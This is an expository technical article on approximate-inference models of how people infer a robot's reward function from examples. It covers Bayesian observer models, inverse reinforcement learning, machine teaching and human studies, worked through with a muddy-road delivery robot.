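# Approximate-inference models of how people infer a robot's objective from examples

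## How watching a robot can reveal its objective

Most robots that plan their own behavior search for the course of action that scores highest on a formula called a reward function, or objective. This formula determines how the robot makes trade-offs. A self-driving car whose formula puts a lot of weight on distance from other vehicles will brake and merge behind a car in the next lane, while one whose formula favors speed will accelerate and merge in front. Passengers who understand how their car makes this trade-off can anticipate the braking, but others may be frightened or take the wheel unnecessarily.

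People can get a feel for a robot's objective by spending time around it. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, calls this passive familiarization and says it can take a passenger in a self-driving car hours or even days, depending on which situations the car happens to encounter. Alternatively, a program (the teacher) can select a few situations and show a person (the observer) what the robot does in each. To select well, the teacher has to predict what the observer will conclude from each example. An observer model is a formal rule for making that prediction. The simplest one assumes that people infer flawlessly, while approximate-inference models account for some of the ways in which real people fall short of that.

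### Features, weights and a muddy road

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, write the reward function as a weighted sum:

R = θ · φ

Here φ is a list of reward features, measurable properties of behavior such as distance traveled or closeness to another car, and θ is the matching list of reward weights, which set how much each feature counts. Each feature of a whole trajectory is the sum of that feature's values at each moment, with an optional discount on later moments. Because a feature can be as complicated a function as the designer likes, writing the reward as a weighted sum rules out very little.

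Given a situation E and weights θ, the robot's optimal behavior is the possible trajectory with the highest θ · φ. θ* denotes the true weights. Here, an example is one situation together with the robot's optimal behavior in it under θ*.

A small case makes this concrete. A delivery robot pays 1 for every step and m for every patch of mud it crosses, so its features are steps and patches and its weights are −1 and −m. The true value is m = 3. The observer knows what a step costs, and knows that mud may matter, but considers m = 1, m = 3 and m = 5 equally likely. (Fixing the price of a step loses nothing. If both weights doubled, the robot would still take the same routes, so behavior can only ever reveal the ratio between them.)

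Suppose the direct route always takes 4 steps. The table shows what the robot would do on three roads under each value of m, and compares the cost of the direct route with the cost of going round.

| Road | m = 1 | m = 3 (true) | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road: no mud | straight on | straight on | straight on |
| Short detour: one patch, 6 steps to go round | crosses (5 against 6) | goes round (7 against 6) | goes round (9 against 6) |
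| Long detour: one patch, 8 steps to go round | crosses (5 against 8) | crosses (7 against 8) | goes round (9 against 8) |

With a single patch, the robot goes round exactly when the detour adds fewer than m steps.

### Bayes' rule on the muddy road

Bayes' rule says how a belief over candidate weights should change once the observer has seen some behavior ξ:

P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to θ before seeing the behavior. P(ξ | θ) is the likelihood, how probable this behavior would be if θ were the robot's weights. Multiplying the two for every candidate θ and rescaling the results so they add up to 1 gives the posterior, the observer's new belief.

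The exact observer uses the simplest likelihood, which is 1 if the behavior is optimal under the candidate weights and 0 if it isn't. A soft likelihood would make a poorly fitting candidate less probable without ever ruling it out. On the empty road, the robot drives straight on under any of the three values, so every likelihood is 1 and each candidate's probability stays at 1/3. Even a hundred deliveries down the same road would not change these probabilities. In Huang and colleagues' highway version, a car with no traffic near it keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it trades efficiency against distance from others.

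On the short-detour road, the robot takes the detour. A robot with m = 1 would have crossed, so the probability of m = 1 drops to 0, and the probabilities of m = 3 and m = 5 rise from 1/3 to 1/2 each. On the long-detour road, the robot crosses, which a robot with m = 5 would not have done. An observer who has seen both examples multiplies the prior by both likelihoods and assigns probability 1 to m = 3.

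What an observer infers also depends on their prior. Someone who starts out fairly sure that robots don't care about mud might give the three values probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the short-detour example, this person gives m = 3 a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the observer who started with even odds.

An example is useful only if the candidates disagree about the best route, and mud alone doesn't guarantee that. If the way round took 12 steps, the robot would cross the mud under all three values, and watching it would be as uninformative as watching it on an empty road. Huang gives a similar example in a grid world. A robot earns 10 at a dark-blue square and 1 at a light-blue one, and loses 10 on grey squares. The observer doesn't know which blue square is worth more, or whether grey is bad. If the robot starts next to the dark-blue square, it steps onto it, and the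 observer doesn't learn whether grey is bad. If it starts next to the light-blue square, it ignores the small reward and walks all the way round the grey squares to the large one, which shows both that dark blue is worth more and that grey is bad.

### Turning inverse reinforcement learning around

In machine learning, inferring a reward function from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behavior. Researchers have mostly used IRL to let machines learn from people. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) explains that people are very bad at writing down what they want, so a robot does better to treat their actions as evidence of it. The robot holds a belief over a person's reward weights, assumes the person is more likely to choose action sequences that earn more reward, and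 updates the belief by Bayes' rule. This is the same calculation as in the muddy road example, except that here the robot watches and the person acts.

When a robot teaches its objective, the roles swap, so the robot acts and the person infers the weights. The equation can stay the same, but the learner's likelihood is no longer known. An engineer specifies the likelihood for a machine learner, which applies it exactly. With a human learner, the robot has to guess the likelihood, and if it guesses badly, it will choose examples suited to a different learner.

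### Evidence that people infer this way

In psychology, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people make sense of an action by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer expects an agent to take a roughly efficient path to its goal, and infers the goal by combining how probable the path would be for each possible goal with how plausible each goal was to begin with. The likelihood in this model is soft, meaning that the agent can depart from the best action, and a parameter β sets how strictly the agent sticks to it.

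In their first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a 17-by-9 grid with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. The dot was introduced as an alien, and there were 99 animations in all. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the wall was solid, a dot going round it could equally well have been heading for A or B, and viewers rated the two about the same. When a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B, viewers rated B lower after seeing the same path. This result is a lot like the muddy road, since viewers were taking into account a route the dot had not used.

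The researchers compared the average ratings with several models. An inverse-planning model in which the agent occasionally changes its goal correlated with them at 0.97 under cross-validation (a check against overfitting), while a version with one fixed goal reached 0.82. That comparison makes inverse planning look a little better than it should, because a crude heuristic that uses only the dot's latest movement reached 0.96. The heuristic and inverse planning agree on most of the animations. They differ when the latest steps are ambiguous but the earlier path isn't, and in those cases people's ratings were closer to inverse planning. After a dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equally likely.

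In a second experiment, also with 16 people, viewers saw most of a path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. The changing-goal model correlated with their answers at 0.95 and the heuristic at 0.91.

The third experiment is the closest to teaching a robot's objective. Its 23 participants saw between one and four complete paths, then judged which of two routes the agent would take from a new starting point. The best model in this experiment allowed for a stop on the way to the final goal, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the judgments. The correlation was 0.54 for the changing-goal model and the heuristic, extended to make such predictions, and −0.03 for the fixed-goal model. People inferred a stop more readily when the apparent detour was larger, and more readily still when paths from several starting points detoured through the same spot.

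These correlations are high, and heuristics that judge the goal at a glance do not explain the third experiment at all. But different versions of the model won in different experiments, and the best-fitting β ranged from 0.5 to 5. The results are decent support for the general idea that people judge a path against the efficient alternatives, but much weaker support for any particular likelihood a teacher might use. The correlations also concern averages over small groups, which can hide much variation between individuals. In addition, people had to infer a place on a map. How many extra steps a robot will walk to avoid mud is a different kind of quantity, and probably harder to infer from a path. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later extended the approach to an agent's beliefs and perceptions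 as well as its desires, again inferred from its movements in space.

In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger extends the idea by treating the whole human capacity to reason about other minds as a form of IRL. People assume that others act to gain rewards and avoid costs, and use that assumption to infer the mental states behind their actions. Bayes' rule suits this inference because one action usually has several possible explanations. If a friend doesn't turn up for coffee, she may have lost track of time, mixed up the date, or gone to the café's other branch, and a sensible person weighs all of these possibilities.

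Jara-Ettinger also identifies two limits of the account. Human desires depend on context and on one another (coffee in the morning, or only after food), and a reward function that assigns a number to each state of the world captures this badly. Actions alone also don't reveal how many rewards and costs are involved, so observers must make strong assumptions. People watching a robot can face the same problem even though its objective is a weighted sum, because they may not know that it is. Someone who sees the delivery robot go around one patch of mud and through another could decide that it avoids mud only when it is carrying food, and neither example would prove them wrong.

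### The teacher's problem

Setting such doubts aside for the moment, Huang and colleagues assume an observer who knows which features matter and updates by Bayes' rule. The teacher knows θ* and can compute the robot's optimal behavior in any situation. Its problem is to choose the situations E₁ to Eₙ that make this probability as large as possible:

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

where each ξ is the robot's optimal behavior in the corresponding situation. The teacher never stages or exaggerates anything. It controls only where the robot acts.

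Huang derives the same target from a measure of how wrong the observer is. The distance from the observer's belief to complete certainty in θ* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) equals −log P(θ*). An example's value is the amount by which it reduces this distance. Over a series of examples the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reduction depends only on the initial and final probabilities of θ*. On the muddy road, the distance starts at log 3 (about 1.10), falls to log 2 (about 0.69) after one good example, and reaches 0 after the second.

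Trying every possible set of situations is out of the question for anything realistic. The driving simulator in Huang and colleagues has 21,216 situations, which makes roughly 5 × 10³⁶ different sets of ten. So the teacher works greedily, one example at a time:

1. Start from the observer's prior.
2. For each available situation, compute what the robot would do there under θ*, and what the observer model predicts the observer would believe after seeing it.
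3. Keep the situation that gives θ* the highest probability, and make the resulting belief the new starting point.
4. Repeat until no situation raises the probability further, or until the set reaches its limit, which Huang and colleagues put at ten examples.

This takes at most ten passes through the 21,216 situations. When the weights can take any value in a range, the teacher estimates the probabilities from a random sample of candidates.

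For the delivery robot, the exact observer would assign m = 3 a probability of 1/3 after seeing the empty road and 1/2 after seeing either muddy one. Either muddy road works as the first example, so suppose the teacher picks the short detour. On the second pass, showing the empty road or repeating the short detour would leave the probability at 1/2, but showing the long detour raises it to 1. No third example can raise it further, so the teacher stops with two.

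Greedy selection can miss the best set of examples, because the best pair may not include the best single example. But suppose the observer starts with a uniform prior and permanently rules out candidates. Each example then rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so showing it later can't eliminate more new ones than showing it earlier. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy set eliminates at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) as many wrong candidates as the best set of the same size. The guarantee applies only to the modeled observer, and a real person may not rule out the same candidates.

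### How to tell whether someone has learned

The experiment tests prediction, because a passenger needs to know what the car will do next. Participants see a new situation with four possible trajectories and pick the one they think matches the car's style. Asking them to write down θ would not work, since most people could not do that even for their own driving. Huang and colleagues note that asking them to drive the way the car would is little better, because people find it hard to drive in a style other than their own.

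The observer model also makes predictions of this kind. For each candidate θ, it multiplies the probability of a given behavior in the new situation by the observer's current belief in θ, then adds up the results. Baker and colleagues used this formula in their third experiment. Suppose the delivery robot now faces three patches of mud on its 4-step direct route, and the way round takes 14 steps. With m = 3 it should cross, since 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 is less than 14. With m = 5 it should go round, since crossing would total 19. An observer who has seen only the short-detour example is split evenly between those two values, and so gives each route a probability of one half. An observer who has seen both examples predicts with certainty that the robot will cross.

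The choice of test matters as much as the choice of example. On a road where all three values of m lead to the same route, even people who have learned nothing answer correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for test situations that allow a wide variety of trajectories, and required the wrong options to score clearly worse under the car's true weights so that the four options would not look too much alike. The situations also have to be new, because anyone who has watched the car drive a road can repeat what it did there.

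## The exact observer and why its shortest example sets fail people

Written out in full, the exact observer's likelihood for a behavior ξ in a situation E is:

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if θ · φ(ξ) ≥ θ · φ(ξ′) for every trajectory ξ′ possible in E, and 0 otherwise

An example can only rule out candidates, so if the observer starts by giving every candidate the same probability, the remaining candidates are always equally probable.

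### How an example limits the weights

Rearranging the condition gives an inequality for each path the robot could have taken but didn't:

θ · (φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

The part in brackets is a list of known numbers, the differences between the features of the robot's path and those of the alternative. Only the weights are unknown. The inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary through the origin, and the true weights must lie on one side, called a half-space. Each alternative path adds another half-space, and the weights that remain possible lie where all the half-spaces overlap.

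On the short-detour road, the delivery robot walks 6 steps around the mud instead of 4 steps through one patch, a difference of 2 steps and −1 patch. With weights of −1 per step and −m per patch, the inequality becomes −2 + m ≥ 0, so m is at least 2, which eliminates m = 1. On the long-detour road, the robot crosses the mud, a difference of −4 steps and 1 patch compared with going round. The inequality becomes 4 − m ≥ 0, so m is at most 4, which eliminates m = 5. As before, only m = 3 is left.

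That certainty depends on there being only three candidates. If m could be any number, the same two examples would only narrow it to between 2 and 4. On the three-patch road from the prediction test, the way round takes 14 steps. A robot with m = 3 crosses, because crossing counts as 13 steps, but one with m = 3.5 would go round, because crossing would count as 14.5. Seeing the robot cross there would lower the upper limit to about 3.33. Seeing it go round on a similar road with a 12-step way round would raise the lower limit to about 2.67. But to learn from these roads, a person has to notice that 13 is less than 14 and more than 12, which is harder than comparing 7 with 8 or 6. Examples that pin down the weights more precisely usually require finer comparisons.

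### Covering the limits with the fewest examples

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) uses these inequalities to choose examples automatically. Its teaching algorithm draws many weight vectors at random and counts how many satisfy every inequality so far. It then picks the starting point whose optimal path reduces the count the most. On one of the paper's maps, a robot can reach its goal by a short route over dark squares, which carry a high penalty, or a long route over light squares, which carry a low one. The algorithm shows a single path, starting near the point where the two routes have about the same total penalty. A simulated learner needed about 16 times as many randomly chosen examples to do equally well on that map, and about 8 times as many on another.

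*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) addresses two problems with counting random weight vectors. The count becomes unreliable when there are many features, and it can make the teacher stop much too early. If the robot has two equally good moves from the same place and the teacher shows both, the surviving weights lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the count drops to zero even though infinitely many candidates remain. Brown and Niekum instead use a fixed target, the region of all weights that make the robot's behavior optimal everywhere. Their teacher lists the half-spaces that bound this region and drops any that the others already imply. It works out which of the remaining half-spaces each possible example supplies, then repeatedly picks the example that supplies the most missing ones. This treats choosing examples as a set cover problem.

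On 20 random grid worlds with eight features, the set-cover teacher showed about 17 single moves on average, took just under a second, and left the learner choosing the wrong action in 0.7 percent of places. The most careful version of the volume method showed about 8 moves, took nearly three hours, and left the learner wrong in 19 percent of places. There may be no fast way to find the smallest set. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proved that finding the smallest set is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly) for a related learner that copies actions instead of inferring weights.

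In the muddy-road case, the target region has two boundaries, m ≥ 2 and m ≤ 4. Each of the two examples supplies one of them, so no complete set can have fewer than two examples.

### What the two examples demand of a person

To infer from the detour that m is at least 2, a person has to score both routes under each candidate value. With three values and two routes, that takes six small sums. Someone who doesn't do them will probably still gather that the robot's objective penalizes mud, but not by how much. With a car on a highway, the possible trajectories form a continuum, and the exact observer must determine, for each candidate value, whether the observed trajectory was the best of them all. Huang and colleagues say this is the assumption they most want to relax.

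The exact observer also rules out a candidate objective over any difference between two paths, however small. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, the exact teacher stopped after one example, because every wrong candidate would have produced a trajectory at least slightly different from the one shown. A human viewer doesn't have the car's exact coordinates, so many of those trajectories may look the same.

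People also forget examples. Suppose someone watches both muddy roads but later remembers only the crossing. That example is compatible with m = 1 and m = 3, so this person should give each a probability of 1/2, and may well expect the robot to cross mud to save two steps. A minimal set is especially vulnerable to forgetting because it has no repetition. Each boundary comes from one example, so if a person forgets that example, the objectives it ruled out become possible again. All of this also assumes that the person noticed the mud.

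### One misreading is enough

Suppose a person watches the robot take the short detour but counts 8 steps instead of 6. A robot with m = 3 would have crossed, at a cost of 7, rather than walk 8 steps. Only m = 5 explains what the person thinks they saw, so the probability of m = 3 drops to 0. Later updates only multiply that 0, so even a hundred more examples, all read correctly, would not bring back m = 3, the true value.

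In the next example, the robot crosses the mud on the long-detour road, and this time the person counts correctly. A robot with m = 5 would have gone round, so the probability of m = 5 also drops to 0. All three candidates now have probability 0, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 would mean dividing by zero, so the exact observer is left with no belief at all. A real person would more likely suspect a miscount, or decide that the robot is a bit erratic, and carry on with a rough idea of what it does.

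A teacher that tests people as it goes has the same problem. After the two muddy roads, its model of the person gives m = 3 a probability of 1. If the person then predicts that the robot will cross mud to save two steps, the answer fits only m = 1, which the model has already ruled out. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) cite this inability to absorb conflicting information as one reason for replacing the exact observer with a softer model, which can be reset when the conflict is severe.

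### Testing minimal sets on people

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lee, Admoni and Simmons, tested set-cover examples on human learners. In the first of its two studies, 54 people watched an agent play three simple grid games, one of them a version of the delivery task, and then predicted its path in new layouts. The researchers used abstract shapes and colors to hide what each game represented, so that nobody could rely on what they already thought about mud. One group saw the minimal set of two or three examples for each game. The other groups saw the same number of examples, but theirs narrowed down the weights less.

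An exact observer would have answered every test correctly after seeing the minimal set, but the people who saw it got only 61 percent right. The group with moderately informative examples got 65 percent, and the group with the least informative ones got 67 percent. These differences are well within chance, and with 18 people per group the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction, so it doesn't show that minimal sets are worse than other sets of the same size. People also tended to rate the theoretically most informative examples as the least informative. The researchers suspect that people need some of the "redundant" examples that a set-cover teacher leaves out.

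The second study, with 108 people, gave everyone five examples per game, in theory enough to convey everything there was to know. Some participants saw examples chosen to look simple and to resemble the one before, so the only change might be a single new patch of mud. Others saw examples chosen to look cluttered and to differ from the one before. An exact observer would have learned equally well from both, because clutter doesn't affect the inequalities. On the hardest tests, however, people who saw the simple, similar examples got 45 percent right, and the others got 31 percent. There was no clear difference on easier tests. Even with five examples, no group averaged more than half right on the hardest tests.

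Some participants may not have been inferring weights. One described mostly "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage" and matching movements to them. Comments that suggested reasoning about rewards were more common, but the tutorial had told everyone which features earned or lost points, which may have encouraged this reasoning.

### Learners who can recall only a little

A study of a much simpler task isolates the effect of limited recall. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, taught people to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. Their model of the learner compares a new line with remembered examples, and gives category 1 this probability:

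(b + S₁)^γ / [(b + S₁)^γ + (b + S₂)^γ]

S₁ and S₂ are the new line's total similarity to the remembered examples in each category. Similarity falls exponentially as the difference in length grows. The constant b stands for irrelevant memories. The exponent γ determines how reliably a person chooses the category with the larger total. A low γ represents someone who retrieves only a few examples before deciding, so chance plays a large part, while a very high γ represents someone with unlimited recall. Patil and colleagues obtained a γ of about 4.8 by fitting the model to people's answers in an earlier experiment, then multiplied it by ten to represent unlimited recall.

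They then computed the best 20 training lines for each version. For the learner with limited recall, the best set puts all the lines in two clumps, far from the boundary between the categories. For the learner with unlimited recall, only the lines closest to the boundary matter, and many sets are equally good. The models' predicted error rates were:

| Training lines | Limited recall | Unlimited recall |
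|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outward from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps next to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random (average) | 33.2% | 26.2% |

No learner could do better than 21.6 percent, because the correct category of some lines was partly random. A teacher that assumes unlimited recall might choose the far clumps by chance, but it has no reason to prefer them to the near clumps, which are worse than random lines for a learner who confuses similar examples in memory. A teacher that assumes an exact observer is in the same position, because any two sets that eliminate the same candidates are equally good for that observer. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, even a random series of driving situations taught an exact observer perfectly.

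Patil and colleagues gave each of 600 people one of the four kinds of training set, followed by 60 test lines without feedback. People did best with the training set designed for limited recall, as the fitted model had predicted. This is good evidence that a teacher should allow for forgetting, but the advice to stay far from the boundary doesn't carry over directly to robots. Someone sorting lines can guess that the boundary is about midway between two distant clumps of examples. But if people saw the delivery robot avoid mud when the way round was no longer than the direct route, they would learn only that mud isn't a bonus. Roads where the choice is fairly close are the informative ones for judging the size of the mud penalty, although people also find them harder to read.

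### Comparing the robot with what the person expected

Every half-space comes from comparing the robot's path with an alternative, so the exact observer's conclusions depend on which alternatives it considers. The usual shortcut is to change one move in the robot's path and have the robot act optimally from there. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people don't do this. Their delivery robot also has a penalty for mud three times its penalty for a step. After seeing it take a two-step detour, a person might well expect it to take a four-step detour too, and be surprised when it goes straight through the mud. The one-move method never generates the four-step detour, but it does generate paths that first avoid the mud and then go through it, which no set of weights in the delivery task would produce.

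Their teacher therefore keeps a running model of what the person believes:

1. It draws several sets of weights from the region that the examples so far have left open.
2. For each possible next situation, it works out what a robot with each of those weights would do, and compares this with what the real robot does.
3. It turns every difference into a half-space, and shows the example that shrinks the open region the most.
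4. It updates the region and starts again.

The model of the learner is still exact, in that an eliminated set of weights never returns, but the alternatives now come from beliefs a person might plausibly hold at that point.

The researchers tested this with 216 people and later excluded four as outliers. Each person watched five to seven examples in each of three grid games, then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts per game. Half saw examples chosen by the new method and half saw examples chosen by the one-move method. In each game, all the example sets narrowed the weights to a region of the same size, so in theory they conveyed the same amount of information.

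The two groups did about equally well overall, but people taught with the belief model did worse than the others on easy tests (83 percent correct versus 90 percent) and better on hard ones (44 percent versus 37 percent). The difference on hard tests only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). People taught with the belief model also reported more mental effort and replayed the examples slightly more often.

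The loss on easy tests came almost entirely from one part of the belief-model group. The half that saw examples with two features at a time before combining all three got 91 percent of the easy tests right, while the half without this ordering got 75 percent. This fits an explanation Lee, Simmons and Admoni offered two years later, that the lessons may have moved past the early ideas too quickly. An exact observer fully absorbs each example at once, so a teacher that relies on this model has no reason to slow down. Choosing the most surprising next example seems to help people with the subtle cases, at some risk to the basic ones.

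### Where the exact observer is still useful

The exact observer works well for identifying situations that can't teach anything, such as the empty road or the patch of mud with a 12-step way round. A teacher can discard both without knowing anything about the person watching, because even the most careful viewer would learn nothing from them.

Even a plain-language version of this idea can improve teaching. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to choose informative paths for a robot learner. Half received only a general request, and 5 of those 40 found an optimal set. The other 40 also read that a path is more informative when the alternatives near its starting point are good options too, and 17 of them found an optimal set. The second group's examples left the robot less uncertain than the first group's on all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

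The exact observer also predicts which tests people will find difficult. In the two 2021 studies combined, people got 89 percent right when a wide range of weights would have led the robot to take the correct path, 68 percent when the range was narrower, and 36 percent when it was narrowest. Their confidence fell too. The prediction holds even though people aren't exact observers, because a rough idea of the robot's priorities is usually enough to predict a path that many different weights lead to, but not one that very few lead to.

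## Observers with a soft likelihood

Huang and colleagues relax the exact observer's all-or-nothing rule in two models. In both, the observer works out the best path ξ_θ under each candidate θ and judges its distance d from ξ, the path the robot actually took. The models differ in how the observer uses d.

### Two ways to forgive a small difference

The threshold observer still sorts candidates into possible and impossible, but lets small differences pass:

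P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d(ξ_θ, ξ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Here τ is the observer's tolerance. The exact observer is the special case in which d measures lost reward and τ is 0.

The second model uses a soft likelihood, which shrinks with distance but never reaches zero:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−β·d(ξ_θ, ξ))

The sharpness β, which Huang and colleagues write as λ, sets how fast a candidate's likelihood shrinks with distance. At β = 1, each extra unit of distance multiplies the likelihood by about 0.37.

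In the muddy-road example, let d be the reward the robot would have wasted by taking the observed path if θ were its objective. On the short-detour road, the robot went round, for a reward of −6. If m = 1, crossing would have given −5, so d is 1. If m = 3 or m = 5, going round was the best choice, so d is 0. On the long-detour road, the robot crossed. If m = 5, crossing gave −9 and going round would have given −8, so d is 1. For the other two values of m, d is 0. The wrong candidates, m = 1 and m = 5, therefore each imply that the robot wasted only one step's worth of reward.

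A threshold observer with τ = 0.5 therefore behaves like the exact observer here. With τ = 1.5 it learns nothing from either road, however many times the robot repeats them. The soft observer at β = 1 multiplies the probability of m = 1 by 0.37 after the detour and that of m = 5 by 0.37 after the crossing. The probability of m = 3 is then 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.37), or 0.58, and a second showing of both roads raises it to 0.79.

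Both models cope better with the person who miscounted the short detour as 8 steps. With τ = 1.5, the threshold observer keeps m = 3, since a robot with m = 3 would have wasted only one step. If the person had counted 10 steps, this observer would have permanently eliminated m = 3. The soft observer can recover from any miscount, given enough further examples. After the miscounted detour and a correctly counted crossing, it gives m = 3 a probability of 0.47, and one more correctly counted pair of roads raises that to 0.71.

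### What counts as close

Huang and colleagues consider three distances, and each stands for a different human limitation.

Lost reward, the distance used so far, models a person who has trouble adding up and comparing the values of two paths. If 7 and 8 feel about the same to them, they can't be sure that a robot with m = 3 prefers 7.

Physical distance describes a person who can add up rewards well enough but can't tell similar-looking paths apart. It is the average gap between the robot's positions on the two paths at the same moment:

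d(ξ_θ, ξ) = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t(ξ_θ) − s_t(ξ)‖

where s_t is the position at time t and T is the number of moments. Huang draws on perception research for this choice: straight-line distance roughly matches how people judge similarity when the dimensions of what they see are hard to pull apart, as with the location of an object. If the two paths take different amounts of time, the teacher has to line them up first.

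The choice of distance measure changes which examples look informative. Suppose the short detour runs one row to the side of the direct route and the long detour runs two. The wrong candidate is off by 1 in lost reward in both examples, but the long-detour example is more informative when measured by physical distance, because a robot with m = 5 would have been two rows away from where the person saw it.

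The third and crudest distance is 0 if the two paths follow the same strategy and infinite if they don't. Someone with this limitation remembers that the car merged behind the other one, but not how closely. Crossing mud and going round it are different strategies, so on the muddy road this observer reaches the same conclusions as the exact one. Because the distance is always 0 or infinite, changing τ or β has no effect, and the threshold and exponential rules give the same model. Two rules and three distances therefore give five different models rather than six.

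Lost reward and physical distance can give very different results. If an objective heavily penalizes closeness to other cars, shifting a path slightly sideways can change its reward a lot but barely change how it looks on a screen. I expect physical distance to suit people watching short clips, and in the driving experiment the examples that taught people best did come from the threshold rule with physical distance.

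### The same formula from a noisy expert

The exponential rule with lost reward began as a way of learning from imperfect experts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used more than 100,000 miles of GPS records to infer what 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers were trading off when they chose routes. Drivers don't follow the best route under any single set of weights, so an exact likelihood would soon rule out every candidate.

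Their solution starts from the drivers' average features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce these averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to as little as possible beyond the averages. In symbols, it maximizes

−Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ)

subject to two conditions: the average of φ(ξ) must equal the drivers' average, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Attach a multiplier to each condition, θ to the first and μ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero:

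−log P(ξ) − 1 + θ · φ(ξ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(ξ) gives

P(ξ | θ) = e^(θ · φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ e^(θ · φ(ξ′))

The normalizer Z(θ) sums over every possible path so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the match with the drivers' averages. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely. This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, and multiplying θ · φ by β makes its sharpness adjustable.

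An algorithm fits the weights by comparing the average features of the observed paths with those the current weights predict, then adjusting the weights until the two agree. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this procedure. The simple formula holds only when the outcome of each move is certain, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. Otherwise, the probability of a path also depends on chance. The delivery robot's moves always succeed, so the formula applies to it.

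Getting from the noisy expert to the soft observer takes one line of algebra. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(β θ · φ(ξ_θ)), the term for the best path under θ. Every reward then becomes a shortfall from the best reward:

P(ξ | θ) = e^(−β·d(ξ_θ, ξ)) / Σ e^(−β·d(ξ_θ, ξ′))

An observer who reasons flawlessly about a slightly erratic robot therefore reaches the same beliefs as one who misjudges the rewards of a perfect robot. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) also note in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* that the two assumptions lead to the same computations.

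### The normalizer on the muddy road

Huang and colleagues left the normalizer out of their experiments after finding that it made very little difference to their results. The equivalence strictly requires it, however, because Bayes' rule compares different values of θ for the same path. The normalizer is the same for every path under a given θ, but it varies with θ.

The robot can either cross the mud or take the detour. At β = 1, a robot with mud penalty m takes the short detour with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2−m)). When the detour is long, it crosses the mud with probability 1 / (1 + e^(m−4)).

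| | m = 1 | m = 3 (true) | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round the short detour, unnormalized | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes round the short detour, normalized | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Crosses on the long-detour road, unnormalized | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Crosses on the long-detour road, normalized | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Belief after both examples, unnormalized | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Belief after both examples, normalized | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

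The two observers end with fairly similar beliefs but differ along the way. After the detour alone, the unnormalized observer gives m = 3 and m = 5 the same probability, 0.42. The normalized observer gives m = 5 a probability of 0.49 and m = 3 only 0.37. An erratic robot with m = 3 saves one step by going round, so it would sometimes cross by mistake. One with m = 5 saves three steps and would almost never cross. After seeing the robot avoid mud once, the normalized observer therefore leans towards a penalty larger than the true one.

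With the normalizer, a teacher who shows one-sided examples can make the true objective less probable. A second showing of the short detour, for instance, lowers the probability of m = 3 from 0.37 to 0.35, because it is stronger evidence for m = 5. This cannot happen without the normalizer, because the true objective then always has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible value.

The comparison with the best path is necessary, however, if the normalizer is dropped. Suppose the observer used e^(β θ · φ(ξ)) alone. The short detour costs 6 under every value of m, so seeing it would not change the observer's beliefs about m. Crossing mud costs least when m is small, so seeing the robot cross would raise the probability of m = 1 to 0.87.

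### Repetition and higher stakes

The teacher stops after the two muddy roads for the exact observer, but has reason to continue for the normalized soft observer at β = 1, because repeating the pair raises the probability of m = 3 from 0.51 to 0.69. A third showing raises it to 0.82, and it reaches 0.95 at the limit of ten examples.

The model treats every showing as new evidence. This is reasonable if the noise is in the robot, because an erratic robot could have acted differently on a second run down the same road. But if the robot is perfect and the observer has misjudged the road, they may misjudge it the same way the second time. Repetition would help someone who was distracted during the first showing much more than someone who consistently underestimates the length of detours, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

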